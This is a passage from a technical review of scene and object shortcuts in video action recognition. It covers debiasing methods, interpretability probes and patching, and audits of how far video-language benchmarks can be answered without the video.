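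The effect also appears modest on real videos. On ARAS, a set of 1,038 clips showing Kinetics actions in rare scenes, ordinary training reaches 57.6% accuracy, StillMix 59.2% and ALBAR 59.8%. ALBAR therefore classifies about 23 more clips correctly than ordinary training does.

Training with the losses of Choi and colleagues worked less well on SCUBA than ordinary training, which seems to contradict their transfer results. But Choi and colleagues used the losses during pre-training, while Li, Liu and colleagues used them on a network already pre-trained on Kinetics, where it could have learned to rely on scenes.

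### Separating static and dynamic features

*Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) trains two networks side by side. The main network receives ordinary clips. The second network receives either shuffled clips or one frame repeated, so it has to rely on static cues. In another version, the second network processes each frame separately and averages the results.

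The main network then learns to make its features statistically independent of the companion's. HSIC, the measure of dependence, compares which clips in a batch are similar according to each set of features. If both sets group the clips filmed on grass together, HSIC is high. An optional scene loss, like that of Choi and colleagues, makes it harder to predict the place from the main network's features.

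Kobayashi and colleagues tested a TimeSformer on the 32 Kinetics classes that people had found hard to recognise when the frames were shuffled. The table shows the versions whose companion received shuffled or repeated frames. The last two columns give results on HAT's videos, in which people are pasted onto the background from a different action.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Share of accuracy kept with the person erased | Person's action | Background's action |
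|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network alone | 80.9% | 77.0% | 9.6% | 36.3% |
| Independence loss | 74.5% | 70.4% | 16.1% | 30.7% |
| Independence and scene losses | 69.5% | 71.0% | 15.0% | 27.5% |

Even on actions that people need the order of frames to recognize, the network trained normally kept 77% of its accuracy after the HAT software erased the person from the video. The networks trained to avoid the shortcut kept about 70%, so the surroundings were still enough for most of their accuracy. HAT leaves objects in place, and these probably account for part of the accuracy that remained.

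Ordinary accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points in these versions. On all of UCF101, the independence loss lowered accuracy by only half a point, while background error fell from 32.7% to 25.7%. The larger drop is odd if the method leaves dynamic information intact, because the classes chosen for their dependence on frame order should lose the least accuracy. The network may have recognized some of those classes easily from their scenes, even though people could not tell them apart without the movement.

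Low dependence between the two sets of features, as measured by HSIC, also did not reliably indicate low bias. The version with the lowest HSIC kept 73.5% of its accuracy without the person, while another with more than twice the HSIC kept 66.5%. Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller HSIC does not directly mean less static bias.

*DEVIAS* (2023) also separates action from scene, but keeps both and tests how well the network recognises each. *Motion-Guided Semantic Alignment with Negative Prompts for Zero-Shot Video Action Recognition* (2026) uses changes between frames to split a clip into a motion-sensitive stream and a static one.

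### Objects as a shortcut to the verb

For hand actions, the misleading cue is often the object. If most drawers in the training videos are closing, a network may predict "closing" whenever it detects a drawer. *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of verbs and objects. Every verb and every object appears in training, but some combinations appear only in the test.

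Their method, RCORE, counters the shortcut in two ways. It creates new combinations by blending an object from one video into the moving regions of another, and penalises the network if it prefers a frequent combination to the new one. It also alters the order of the frame features f. If f_rev and f_shuf are the verb features from the reversed and shuffled sequences, the second part of the loss is

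L = cos(f, f_rev) + Σ_m p_m log p_m

The first term pushes the features of forward and reversed clips apart. In the second, p_m is the probability of verb m given f_shuf, and lowering the sum makes the network uncertain when the frame order is lost. The first term has a drawback for verbs such as "holding", which look alike in both directions, because the network must encode a difference irrelevant to the answer.

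With InternVideo2, a network pre-trained on video, RCORE raised accuracy on new combinations from 39.5% to 44.0% on a dataset built from Something-Something v2. Accuracy on familiar combinations fell from 51.5% to 50.2%. Both changes were larger on kitchen videos, where the training set covers fewer combinations. Accuracy there rose from 30.3% to 37.3% on new combinations and fell from 47.3% to 41.0% on familiar ones.

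Ahn and colleagues also show that shuffling clips hurts RCORE more than the earlier method it builds on. This is expected, since the loss trains the network to be uncertain about shuffled clips. Results on ordinary clips of new verb-object combinations are better evidence. The earlier method often confuses folding with unfolding on these clips, while RCORE rarely does. The object is the same for both verbs, so a network has to use something else to tell them apart.

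*InstrAct* (2026) addresses the object shortcut in instructional videos with cleaner training data and a module designed to extract actions.

### The price of removing the background

Zhou and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, which is to show the network only the person. They trained classifiers from scratch on Kinetics-50 (the 50 classes used in Mimetics) and blacked out everything outside one person's outline.

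They also built networks that use both the whole video and the cut-out person. In two designs, separate branches process the two inputs, and the network then adds or stacks their features. A third design, Weighted Focus, multiplies the features in the person's region by 1 + α and those elsewhere by 1 − α. The network sets α, and a value of 1 removes the background features.

Finally, they trained each design again with extra videos in which the person appears on a random photograph of a place. All accuracies and errors in the table are percentages.

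| Input | Extra videos | Kinetics-50 | Person's action | Background's action | Mimetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | No | 49.9 | 9.6 | 23.4 | 6.9 |
| Person only | No | 23.5 | 23.3 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Two branches, added | No | 52.2 | 12.8 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Two branches, stacked | No | 51.5 | 12.8 | 19.8 | 8.3 |
| Weighted Focus | No | 52.0 | 12.8 | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| Whole frame | Yes | 46.6 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 10.2 |
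| Two branches, added | Yes | 39.7 | 24.3 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Two branches, stacked | Yes | 43.0 | 23.2 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Weighted Focus | Yes | 23.9 | 22.5 | 1.9 | 10.1 |

With only the person as input, background error falls from 23.4% to 2.1%, which is chance level for 50 classes. This is expected because the network no longer receives the background. Accuracy on Kinetics-50 also falls, from 49.9% to 23.5%.

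Part of the 26-point drop comes from hiding more than the place. The black area also covers other people and anything else outside the person's outline, which can include a violin or a toothbrush. When the violin is covered, the network has to identify violin playing from the arms alone.

The two-branch networks improve on every measure, but they still name the background's action far more often than the person's. The extra videos shift the balance further towards the person. With them, the network that adds its two branches recognises the pasted person as often as the person-only network does, and scores 39.7% on Kinetics-50 instead of 23.5%. A network can therefore make some use of the background and still recognise the person.

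After training on the extra videos, Weighted Focus, by contrast, produced nearly the same results as the person-only network, so it probably learned to set α close to 1 and discard the background.

Part of the improvement may come from training on cut-out people, because the pasted test clips resemble the extra training videos. On Mimetics, which contains no cut-out people, the ordinary network gained only 3.4 points from the extra videos.

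For video-language models, Zhou and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the network. A human-written instruction to watch only the person raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the person's action by 1.8 points, to 40.9%, and lowered its background error by 4.4 points, to 47.0%. The best prompt written by GPT-4.1 improved both scores by more.

Adding "a video of a human" to each answer option lowered background error to 46.7%, but accuracy on the person's action also fell, to 33.9%. The model chose one of the three random options about 19% of the time, up from 9%. A drop in background error is an improvement only if accuracy on the person's action rises.

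### Whether using the scene is an error

All these methods treat reliance on static cues as a fault, but one can object that context is legitimate evidence, which people use too. Someone standing in a pool is more likely to be swimming than skiing, so an observer who ignored the water would make more mistakes. Zhou and colleagues themselves conclude from the drop in performance on Kinetics-50 that the background remains important for understanding actions.

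For some labels, an object is part of the intended concept. Cutting a pineapple requires a pineapple, for example, so the fruit is not a shortcut. *Interaction-Aware Scene Debiasing for Action Recognition* (2025) therefore replaces the background but keeps the objects a person handles. ALBAR instead assumes that no static information should be useful, which Fioresi and colleagues name as a limitation.

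Defenders of debiasing can accept all this and reply that context must not override an action that is plain to see. Bayes' rule makes the reply more precise. Suppose that scene s and the visible behaviour m are independent once the action a is given. Then

P(a | s, m) ∝ P(a) · P(s | a) · P(m | a)

The scene and the person's behaviour each contribute a factor to the odds of an action. Suppose a clip shows someone singing on a baseball field, and the field favours "playing baseball" over "singing" by a hypothetical 50 to 1, with the prior probabilities included. If the person's behaviour favours singing by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are 20 to 1 for singing. If the person is small and blurred, and the behaviour favours singing by only 5 to 1, the combined odds are 10 to 1 for baseball. Answering "baseball" is then a sensible use of the evidence, even though it is wrong for this clip.

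On this view, a network may have a high background error because it gives the scene too much weight or because it is poor at recognising what the person is doing. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that the second cause matters a great deal. Their person-only network is right on 23.5% of ordinary Kinetics-50 clips, so the person provides weak evidence for a network of this kind, and lowering the weight of the scene would not strengthen that evidence.

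Pasted videos cannot settle the dispute, because the cut-out person is itself hard to recognise. *Learning to Deny* (Abdullah, Azad and Rawat, 2026) avoids this problem by using real videos that show an action's usual setting without the action. In some clips, nobody performs the relevant interaction, as when a person is near a piano but does not play it. In the rest, people do something else in the same place, such as dribbling and passing on a basketball court without dunking.

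The test has 3,549 clips in which the action is missing and 675 in which it takes place. Models choose among 11 descriptions, including that action and "none". The best of the 20 open models, VideoLLaMA3-7B, was right on 96.0% of the clips with the action but only 51.5% of those without it. GPT-4o mini was right on 90.1% and 21.5%, respectively.

Thirty-six people were right 86.6% of the time when judging the clips that didn't show the action. They presumably noticed the pianos and basketball courts, but these rarely misled them. This supports the reply by showing that an observer can see the context without basing the answer on it.

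The gap between people and models is probably smaller than it appears from the figures, because the participants only judged whether one given action was absent, while the models had to choose "none" over ten specific descriptions. When Abdullah and colleagues replaced the missing action with an unrelated one, the models chose "none" much more often. The models can therefore reject an action that fits neither the scene nor the movement, and they fail mainly when the wrong answer fits the scene.

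*Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026) finds a similar difference between people and machines on first-person videos. AI models make errors mainly when surrounding objects and mid-level visual features are lost, while people make errors when the actor and the main action are lost.

Abdullah and colleagues propose CausalAct, a prompting method that keeps the context. They prompt a model to identify the people, objects and place, then the interaction and movement, and finally the action. They tested it with Ovis2.5-9B, an open video-language model, on six existing datasets after replacing the correct option with "none". Accuracy rose on all six, for example from 51.2% to 74.3% on HMDB51 and from 16.0% to 37.4% on Something-Something v2.

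The model could have made these gains by answering "none" more readily, without checking the movement, because "none" is the right answer to every question in that experiment. The main benchmark guards against this by using the harmonic mean of accuracy with and without the action, which is low if either accuracy is low. A model that always answered "none" would score zero. VideoLLaMA3-7B has the highest score, 67.0%.

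## What the inside of video classifiers shows

A debiased network can score better on conflict videos without using the person's movement, so researchers have also looked at its activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its answer. Heatmaps locate the parts of a clip that a network responds to, and probes test what information can be read from the activations. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change the input or the activations and measure the effect on the answer.

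### Where a network responds

The last layers of a convolutional network still have a spatial layout. Each channel, or feature detector, holds one number for every region of the frame. Let A_k(i, j) be the number in channel k at position (i, j), and w_k the weight that the classifier gives this channel for a label c. A class activation map adds up the weighted channels at each position:

M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j)

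Regions with high values contributed most to the score for the label. Researchers enlarge the map and lay it over the frame in colour.

Choi and colleagues used these maps to illustrate their debiasing. In their examples, the ordinary network responds to the surroundings and predicts the wrong label, while the debiased network responds to the people and predicts the correct label. The maps cover only the eighth of 16 frames, and the examples are clips that debiasing corrected, so this evidence does not show how often debiasing shifts the response to the people.

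Mänttäri and colleagues measured such maps over 1,575 Something-Something clips instead of choosing examples. They used Grad-CAM, a more general method that weights each channel by how much a small change in it would affect the score, instead of using the classifier's weights. I3D responded to an average of 1.6 separate regions per frame, compared with 3.6 for the convolutional LSTM. I3D's regions were also closer to the centre of the picture, 54 pixels away on average compared with 97.

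I3D often responded to the middle of the frame before anything had moved there. In one clip, it still responded there after the object had left the frame. The position of a bright region is therefore weak evidence of what the network is responding to.

Some heatmaps hardly depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards. In the second, they trained networks on randomly permuted labels, which the networks could only memorise. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both tests.

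Grad-CAM and plain gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the score, passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative influences, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which requires no training. Two other methods still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights. A viewer could easily mistake such a map for evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

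Mänttäri and colleagues chose Grad-CAM partly because it passed these tests. But passing shows only that a map depends on the learned weights. It doesn't show whether the network uses movement or clothing.

### Which frames the answer depends on

The temporal masks of Mänttäri and colleagues, which find the frames whose freezing most reduces a label's score, are an intervention on the input. The mask gives each frame a value m_t between 0 and 1, and the altered clip is

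x̃_t = (1 − m_t) x_t + m_t x̃_{t−1}

When m_t = 1, frame t becomes a copy of the frame before it. The search adjusts the mask in 300 small steps to minimise the label's score plus two penalties, one for long masks and one for masks broken into many pieces. On Something-Something, the masks covered 6.2 of 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for the convolutional LSTM.

The researchers then reversed the frames under the mask instead of freezing them. In a clip of someone clapping, freezing lowered I3D's probability for the correct label from 0.999 to 0.026, while reversal left it at 0.999. A clap looks much the same backwards, so both results are consistent with I3D tracking the hands. In a clip where the camera turned downwards, freezing lowered the probability from 1.000 to 0.001 and reversal lowered it to 0.011, which is expected if I3D was using the direction of the movement.

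The result for a clip of two objects moving apart is harder to interpret. Freezing the masked frames lowered the class probability from 0.994 to 0.083, but reversing them lowered it only to 0.856, although the opposite movement belongs to another class. I3D's prediction may have depended only on some change in these frames, or I3D may have detected the direction from frames outside the mask.

### Counting static and dynamic channels

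Kowal and colleagues tried to measure how much static and dynamic information a layer contains. They compared its activations for two kinds of clip pairs:

- Static pairs show the same video in the same visual style, but with the frames in a different order.
- Dynamic pairs show the same video in the same order, but software has repainted it in two different styles, which changes colours and textures.

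For each channel, they averaged the activations over the whole clip to get one number, then correlated the numbers for the two members of each pair across the dataset. A channel that detects green grass should give similar numbers for a static pair and different ones for a dynamic pair. A channel that detects upward movement should do the opposite.

A softmax turns the layer's correlations into shares. If S_static and S_dynamic are the average correlations, and S_identical is the correlation between identical clips, then

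static share = exp(S_static) / [exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(S_identical)]

and likewise for the dynamic share. The published formula adds up the channels' correlations instead of averaging them. But Kowal and colleagues also put S_identical at 1 for every layer, which is possible only with an average.

They describe the shares as percentages of units, meaning channels. For SlowOnly trained on Kinetics-400, the last layer comes out as 38.4% static and 21.4% dynamic. The remaining 40.2% belongs to the identical pairs, whose correlation is known, so it is possible to work backwards:

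S_static = 1 + log(38.4/40.2) = 0.95

S_dynamic = 1 + log(21.4/40.2) = 0.37

The table applies the same calculation to the other networks.

| Network | Training data | Static share | Dynamic share | Implied static correlation | Implied dynamic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly | Kinetics-400 | 38.4% | 21.4% | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| SlowOnly | Diving48 | 34.0% | 23.1% | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| SlowOnly | Something-Something v2 | 32.6% | 23.6% | 0.70 | 0.38 |
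| FastOnly | Kinetics-400 | 30.9% | 27.3% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| FastOnly | Diving48 | 27.3% | 23.8% | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| FastOnly | Something-Something v2 | 23.0% | 28.5% | 0.25 | 0.47 |

The percentages are therefore not counts of channels. Even with a static correlation of 1 and a dynamic correlation of 0, the formula would give a static share of only 42.2% and a dynamic share of 15.5%. SlowOnly's static share of 38.4% on Kinetics is close to the 42.2% maximum.

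The shares can also change differently from the correlations. SlowOnly's dynamic share rises by about two points from Kinetics to Something-Something because its static correlation falls, while its dynamic correlation hardly changes. FastOnly's dynamic share rises from 27.3% to 28.5% even though its dynamic correlation falls from 0.57 to 0.47.

Even this comparison may not hold. In the 2022 version of the study, Kowal and colleagues reported shares of 21.9% static and 31.6% dynamic for FastOnly on Something-Something, which imply a dynamic correlation of 0.61, higher than on Kinetics. The test clips also differ. The researchers tested the Kinetics networks on repainted ActivityNet videos, but tested the Diving48 and Something-Something networks on repainted videos from those same datasets.

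The static correlation falls much more, and it does so in both versions. Shuffling changes the activations of networks trained on Something-Something far more than those of networks trained on Kinetics, which is consistent with their accuracies on shuffled clips.

The dynamic correlation is harder to interpret because repainting leaves shapes intact. A channel that detects the outline of a bicycle in single frames would respond similarly to both styles, raising the dynamic correlation without detecting any movement. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that shape cannot be fully separated from the two factors. Their results suggest that the effect is substantial, since most of the 3D networks had about the same dynamic share as C2D, a network whose filters each cover one frame.

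Kowal and colleagues also classified each channel individually, which gives a count of each type. A channel is static if only its static correlation exceeds 0.5, dynamic if only its dynamic correlation does, joint if both do, and residual if neither does. SlowOnly trained on Kinetics has only static and joint channels in its last layer, even though the other measure gives it a dynamic share of 21.4%. FastOnly has many dynamic channels on every dataset. However, this method would classify the bicycle detector as joint, although it uses only static cues.

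### Dropping static channels during training

Kowal and colleagues tested whether a SlowFast network trained on Something-Something v2 uses these channels by setting some of them to zero. Removing the most dynamic channels lowered accuracy more than removing the most static ones, but the difference was only about 5% even after 70% were removed. The network seems to depend somewhat more on the channels labelled dynamic.

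They then turned the measurement into a training method, StaticDropout. Ordinary dropout sets random channels to zero during training so that a network does not depend too much on any of them. StaticDropout drops static channels more often. It compares each training clip with a shuffled copy, calculates the correlation S_i for every channel, and makes the chance of dropping channel i proportional to exp(S_i). A channel with a correlation of 1 is therefore only 2.7 times as likely to be dropped as one with a correlation of 0.

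The table gives results for a 50-layer network, and r is the fraction of channels dropped. SomethingElse is a version of Something-Something in which the objects that appear with an action in the test set never appear with that action in training.

| Training | Accuracy, Something-Something v2 | Accuracy, SomethingElse | Dynamic units, Something-Something v2 | Dynamic units, SomethingElse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
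| No dropout | 54.18% | 49.43% | 10.7% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary dropout | 54.55% | 49.79% | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| StaticDropout, r = 0.1 | 55.19% | 50.38% | 56.9% | 34.2% |
| StaticDropout, r = 0.3 | 54.55% | 51.16% | 53.6% | 45.1% |
| StaticDropout, r = 0.5 | 54.01% | 50.06% | 80.0% | 51.4% |

StaticDropout improved accuracy slightly. Its best result beat ordinary dropout by 0.6 points on Something-Something v2 and by 1.4 points on SomethingElse, where relying on the object should hurt accuracy more. Choosing the best of several dropout rates slightly inflates these gains.

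The share of dynamic units changed far more than the accuracy. At r = 0.5 on Something-Something v2, the share was more than four times as high as with ordinary dropout, but accuracy was half a point lower. Kowal and colleagues conclude that a network needs a balance of static and dynamic information. Alternatively, the count of dynamic units may be a poor measure of what the network can do. StaticDropout selects channels by the same kind of correlation that the count uses, so the count could rise without the network becoming much better at recognising movement.

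### What a probe can read

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. If it can tell two conditions apart, the activations contain information that differs between them, but this may not be the difference the researchers have in mind.

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) compares two ten-second bowling clips, one in which the ball hits the pins and one in which it rolls into the gutter. ViViT, a video transformer trained on Kinetics-400, labels both "bowling". A probe trained to distinguish the two clips was 100% accurate at every layer, including layer 0, where the network has barely begun to process them. Chereddy calls the probe a "fingerprint scanner" that picked up superficial differences. With only two clips, any difference in lighting or camera position is enough to tell them apart.

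More clips would prevent a probe from relying on such accidents, but the network may still record only where an object is at each moment, as with V-JEPA's encoder in the test on reversed clips. The probe then computes the direction from those positions. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) call this the coupling problem in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*. The same objection applies to a 2026 study by Joseph and colleagues, who used videos of moving balls to find the layers of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 from which a probe could read the direction of motion.

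Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich designed a test that features of position alone should not pass. They made 3,000 videos of a white ball moving across a plain grey background. For each feature, they followed its activation ψ_t at the ball's location and calculated how it varied together with some property of the motion τ_t, such as speed:

C = (1/T) Σ_t (ψ_t − ψ̄)(τ_t − τ̄)

Here T is the number of frames, and ψ̄ and τ̄ are averages over the clip. The balls start at random positions, including positions outside the picture, chosen so that every place on the screen is equally likely in every frame. If a feature depends only on the ball's current position, its expected activation is then the same number μ at every moment. The expected value of C is

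(μ/T) Σ_t (τ_t − τ̄) = 0

because deviations from an average always add up to zero. A feature whose C is clearly different from zero over the 3,000 videos must depend on something besides the ball's position.

The researchers first applied the test to the individual numbers in each token of the final layer. It flagged 92.1% of them in a VideoMAE fine-tuned on Something-Something v2, 70.3% in VideoMAE before fine-tuning, 55.5% in TimeSformer and 28.7% in V-JEPA 2. It flagged none in DINOv2, an image network that processes each frame separately.

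The result is good evidence that video transformers represent more than a series of still positions. But as Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich stress, it does not identify what a flagged feature represents. In most of the video networks, far more features varied with acceleration than with speed or direction, and the researchers do not know why. A feature that records a frame's place in the sequence could also be flagged if the ball's motion tends to change in a regular way over the clip. Video transformers could contain such features because they receive a code for time. The comparison with DINOv2 could not reveal this, because DINOv2 processes each frame without information about its place in the video.

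### Present but not necessarily used

A network can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich tested whether their temporal features mattered by removing them and measuring accuracy on 1,740 clips from Something-Something v2.

They first separated the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of entries from a large dictionary, with a penalty that keeps most entries at zero. Ideally, each entry stands for one recognisable thing, whereas a single number in the original activations may reflect several.

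Researchers have used sparse autoencoders much more for language and still images than for video. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released *Prisma*, software that can train these autoencoders on the video transformers ViViT and V-JEPA, but its listed ready-made autoencoders are for the image networks CLIP and DINO. They also found that image networks are hard to describe with few features. In CLIP, more than 500 features were typically active for each image patch, compared with 12 to 74 for each token in a small language model.

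Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich trained their autoencoders on activations from 4,000 Something-Something clips. The no-false-positives test flagged less than 3% of the dictionary features in each network. They then erased the directions of the flagged features from the activations. For comparison, they also erased features that showed little or no relation to the ball's motion, and features chosen at random from those not flagged. The table gives the accuracy after each erasure.

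| Network | Nothing erased | Temporal features erased | Features least related to motion erased | Random features erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned | 62.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| TimeSformer | 49.5% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% |

Only VideoMAE lost more points when the researchers removed temporal features than when they removed other features. V-JEPA 2 lost 10 points without its temporal features, but 14 without the features least related to motion. Without that comparison, the 10-point loss would have looked like clear evidence that V-JEPA 2 relies on its temporal features.

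The experiment does not show that V-JEPA 2 classifies these clips without using movement. Features that respond to a rolling ball may not be the ones that matter for a hand folding a cloth, and the autoencoder may separate the features badly. The final classifier can also infer movement from a sequence of static features. *Scaling 4D Representations* reports respectable results on Something-Something for DINOv2, which has no temporal features. In such a system, the classification depends on movement even though no single feature in the encoder represents it.

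### Finding concepts without naming them first

The static and dynamic counts and the ball test can only find the categories that researchers chose beforehand. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, let the categories emerge from the network's activations. Their method has three steps:

1. Within each video, an algorithm groups neighbouring activations that are similar into tubelets, which are connected regions that extend over space and time. One tubelet might follow a cup across the table.
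2. A second algorithm groups similar tubelets from different videos. Each group is a concept.
3. The researchers mask concepts inside the network and measure how much its performance drops.

Masking one concept at a time has little effect, because other parts of a transformer carry much of the same information. Kowal, Dave and colleagues instead mask a large random set of concepts and repeat this thousands of times. For each concept, they average the drop in performance over all the sets that contained it.

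For VideoMAE, masking random sets of concepts ranked their importance much better than masking one concept at a time. Each ranking was tested by removing the top-ranked concepts first and, in a separate run, the bottom-ranked ones first. With masking one at a time, the performance scores were 0.240 and 0.300, respectively, so the ranking hardly separated important concepts from unimportant ones. With random sets, the scores were 0.157 and 0.607.

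Redundant cues can hide shortcuts in the same way. If a model can recognize bowling from either the lane or the pins, removing only one of them may not change its prediction.

In a network trained to track hidden objects, Kowal, Dave and colleagues found concepts for position in the early layers, for containers and collisions in the middle layers, and for objects behind or inside others in the late layers. They found some of the same concepts in networks trained for different tasks. When they removed the lowest-ranked attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) from an action classifier, its accuracy rose by 4.3% and its computation fell by a third.

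The masking shows that a group of activations affects the output, but people name the group by looking at examples. A group that follows a moving hand could represent the hand's shape, its movement or its position in the frame. The method would therefore need a further test, such as repeating the analysis on frozen clips, to distinguish a dynamic concept from a static one that covers a moving object.

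### Copying activations from one bowling clip to another

After the probe failed, Chereddy intervened on the two bowling clips, first setting to zero the 10% of tokens that contributed most to the label "bowling". In the clip with the strike, many of these tokens lay on the rolling ball and the pins. The score for "bowling" before the softmax fell only from 17.00 to 16.66, while the runner-up, "throwing ball", stood at 9.13. At these scores, the network still gave "bowling" about 1,850 times the probability of "throwing ball". In the gutter clip, the "bowling" score fell by 0.02.

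The network may have recognised the bowling alley from the 90% of tokens that remained. But attention also copies information between tokens, so those tokens may already have contained traces of the ball and pins. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. A useful comparison would be to remove the tokens that cover the lane and keep those that cover the ball and the bowler.

Chereddy also measured the difference between the network's activations for the two clips, which grew from about 75 in layer 5 to over 250 in the final layer. Chereddy interprets this as a signal for success or failure that the network builds up internally, even though it gives both outcomes the same label. This growth is weak evidence for such a signal, because activations in a transformer often grow from layer to layer whatever they represent.

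To locate the source of the signal, Chereddy used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. The network processed the gutter clip, but one component at a time received its activations from the strike clip. The components were attention blocks and MLP blocks, which are small networks that process each token separately. Chereddy then compared the resulting change in the final layer with the full difference between the clips:

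recovery = ± (size of the change after patching) / (size of the full difference)

The sign is positive if the two point in roughly the same direction. Attention blocks in layers 4 to 10 recovered between 38% and 54%, and MLP blocks between 42% and 60%. The MLP block recovered more in six of these seven layers. Chereddy concludes that attention gathers the evidence and the MLP blocks combine it into a concept of the outcome.

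The formula overstates how much of the difference a component restores because it leaves out the angle between the two changes. Suppose a patch produces a change half as large as the full difference, but at an angle of 80° to it. The formula gives 50% recovery, although only about 9% of the difference is restored (0.5 × cos 80°). The patching also measures an internal signal rather than the label, which was "bowling" in both runs, so it cannot show what produces that label.

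A study of two clips can show that this network represents them differently and that copying certain activations moves one representation towards the other, but not that the difference concerns the outcome. Chereddy acknowledges that the circuit may depend on features specific to the pair, such as background textures. A simple check would be to compare two strikes in different alleys. If the difference between them grew just as much from layer to layer, the growth would have nothing to do with success or failure. A stronger test would use many strikes and gutter balls from many alleys, and patch activations between clips that differ in outcome but share a lane, bowler and camera position.

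## Whether video-language benchmarks require watching the video

Most tests of video-language models are multiple-choice, and the text of a question can reveal the answer. Suppose the question is what a man does after cracking eggs into a bowl, and the options are whisking them, painting a fence and boarding a train. A model can choose whisking without the clip. Sometimes it does not need the question either, for example if the correct option is usually the longest.

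Static cues still work on video-language benchmarks. In *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022) built an "atemporal probe", which picks one frame from the clip and passes it to an image-text model. This was often enough for strong or even state-of-the-art results on standard question-answering and retrieval tasks. In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022) trained a model on one random frame per clip, and it did surprisingly well against models designed to process time.

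In *Lost in Time*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) gave language models only the text of MVBench, a collection of 20 video tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.3% for guessing. They then assembled TVBench, whose wording reveals much less about the answers. Without video, the same model scored 33.6% on it, against 33.3% for guessing. Even with the video, GPT-4o, VideoChat2 and several other models scored within nine points of guessing, and only five models exceeded 50%.

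Some TVBench tasks still do not depend on time. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) reports that reversing the clips lowered the accuracy of Qwen models on every temporal task in TVBench but hardly affected their accuracy on the other tasks. Even a model that detects the reversal may get the order from the position codes attached to the frames rather than from the images.

### An audit of 115 benchmarks

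Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, tested 115 benchmarks in the same way, using up to 300 questions from each. Their "attackers" are models or simple rules that receive only part of the evidence. There are five levels, and attackers at each level can use more than those at the level before:

1. Options: one attacker always picks the most frequent answer position. Another, Claude Opus 5, reads the options without the question.
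2. Text: Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read the question and the options.
3. Pool: attackers also have the answers to other questions in the benchmark. One of them copies the answer to the most similar earlier question.
4. Frame: Gemini 3.5 Flash receives a single frame, and Opus 5 receives written captions of 32 frames.
5. Order: Gemini 3.5 Flash and the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B receive 32 shuffled frames or an unbroken tenth of the video.

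For a benchmark B on which guessing has accuracy c, the exploitability at level ℓ is

ε_ℓ(B) = max_a acc_B(a) − c

where the maximum covers every attacker a up to that level. Gemini 3.5 Flash also answers the questions normally, with 32 frames from the whole video, and its accuracy s* is the reference. The benchmark breaks at the first level where

ε_ℓ(B) ≥ s* − c − 0.05

In a hypothetical example, guessing scores 25%, Gemini scores 70% with the video, and the best text-only attacker scores 66%. The exploitability is 41 points, above the threshold of 40, so the benchmark breaks at the text level.

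| Level | Benchmarks that break there |
|---|---|
| Options | 17 |
| Text | 13 |
| Pool | 5 |
| Frame | 27 |
| Order | 15 |
| Unbroken | 38 |

The figure for the order level is 115 minus the other figures. In total, 35 benchmarks break before any attacker receives a frame, and 38 survive every level. On four benchmarks, a model given only the text did better than Gemini did with the video.

A benchmark can also count as broken without leaking its answers. The chance level c cancels from both sides of the rule, so the rule only compares the best attacker's score with Gemini's. If Gemini scores 28% and guessing gives 25%, an attacker that guesses is within five points of Gemini. Song and colleagues note that breaks at the option level are especially common where the reference accuracy is close to chance. Some of these benchmarks may be too hard for Gemini. For long videos, Song and colleagues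 reduce the problem by giving Gemini 128 frames when its first score is near chance.

The attacker and the reference are also often different models. Opus 5 may come close to Gemini's score without the video partly because it reasons better. Captions of 32 successive moments can also preserve the order of events, which may be one reason captions came within five points of the reference on 23 benchmarks and a single frame did so on only 8. A benchmark where captions come that close does not require the pictures themselves but may still require their sequence.

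Of the 89 benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, 30 (34%) break before any frame is shown, compared with 5 of the 26 older ones (19%). Song and colleagues suggest this is because language models now write or revise many of the questions, which can make the answer recoverable from the text. Consistent with this, 17 of the 18 breaks at the text and pool levels are in newer benchmarks. But the older group is small, and an overall difference at least this large would occur about one time in six even if both groups had the same underlying rate.

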